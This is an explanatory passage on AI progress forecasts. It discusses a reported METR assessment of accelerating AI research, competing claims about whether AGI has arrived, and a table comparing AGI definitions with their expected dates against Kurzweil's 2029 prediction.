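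There is some evidence that this has begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without human help, less than a year away. Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

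The same assessment led the researcher Tom Davidson to expect AI to automate AI research sooner, but he regards a runaway acceleration afterwards as "far from inevitable" (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). AI can supply more researchers, but experiments also need computing power, and a shortage could slow progress later.

Forecasters who follow these measurements closely have also found them hard to predict. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, guessed in January that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March considered that much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the January guess, though it comes from a different and harder set of tasks.

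### Is AGI already here?

Some people say human-level AI is already here. At the London summit Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "we're already there" and added that the question was academic. *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) reports that on a later occasion Huang had in mind an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in the same spring that AGI was 70 to 80 percent complete and would arrive "within the next couple years". He meant AI that can do almost any intellectual task on a computer, though its abilities would still be uneven. Marcus rejects such claims and says that people mistake fluent imitation for human-like ability.

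Huang, Brockman and Amodei all run companies that profit from confidence in AI, which is a reason to discount their optimism somewhat. But much of the disagreement comes from how people define AGI. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* traces how the definitions became easier to satisfy. One older proposal required a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, when robots kept struggling to handle objects, common definitions narrowed to what a person could do at a computer. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale on which ChatGPT already counted as "emerging AGI".

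Whether Kurzweil's date turns out to be right depends heavily on which definition one applies.

| What counts as AGI | When its proponents expect it | Kurzweil's 2029 would be |
|---|---|---|
| Matching an unskilled person at many nonphysical tasks (Google DeepMind's "emerging AGI") | Already here in 2023 | Six years late |
| Creating a briefly popular billion-dollar app (Huang) | Already here | About three years late |
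| Almost any intellectual task on a computer (Brockman) | By about 2028 | About right |
| All human cognitive capabilities (Hassabis) | 50 percent chance by 2030 | Close to a coin toss |
| Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers (Grace and colleagues) | 50 percent chance by 2047 | Probably too early |
| Full awareness, including memory of its own experience (Brooks) | 50 percent chance by 2200 | Almost certainly too early |

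Kurzweil's prediction is most fairly judged by the test he chose, a Turing test that lasts for hours. He has a good chance of passing that standard because the test involves no physical work and conversation is one of the things current AI does best. Its length still makes it demanding, since a judge has time to return to earlier remarks and check whether the machine remembers them. If a machine passes by 2029, Kurzweil will be right by his own standard, but Brooks will have no reason to withdraw his date if machines still can't wire a house.
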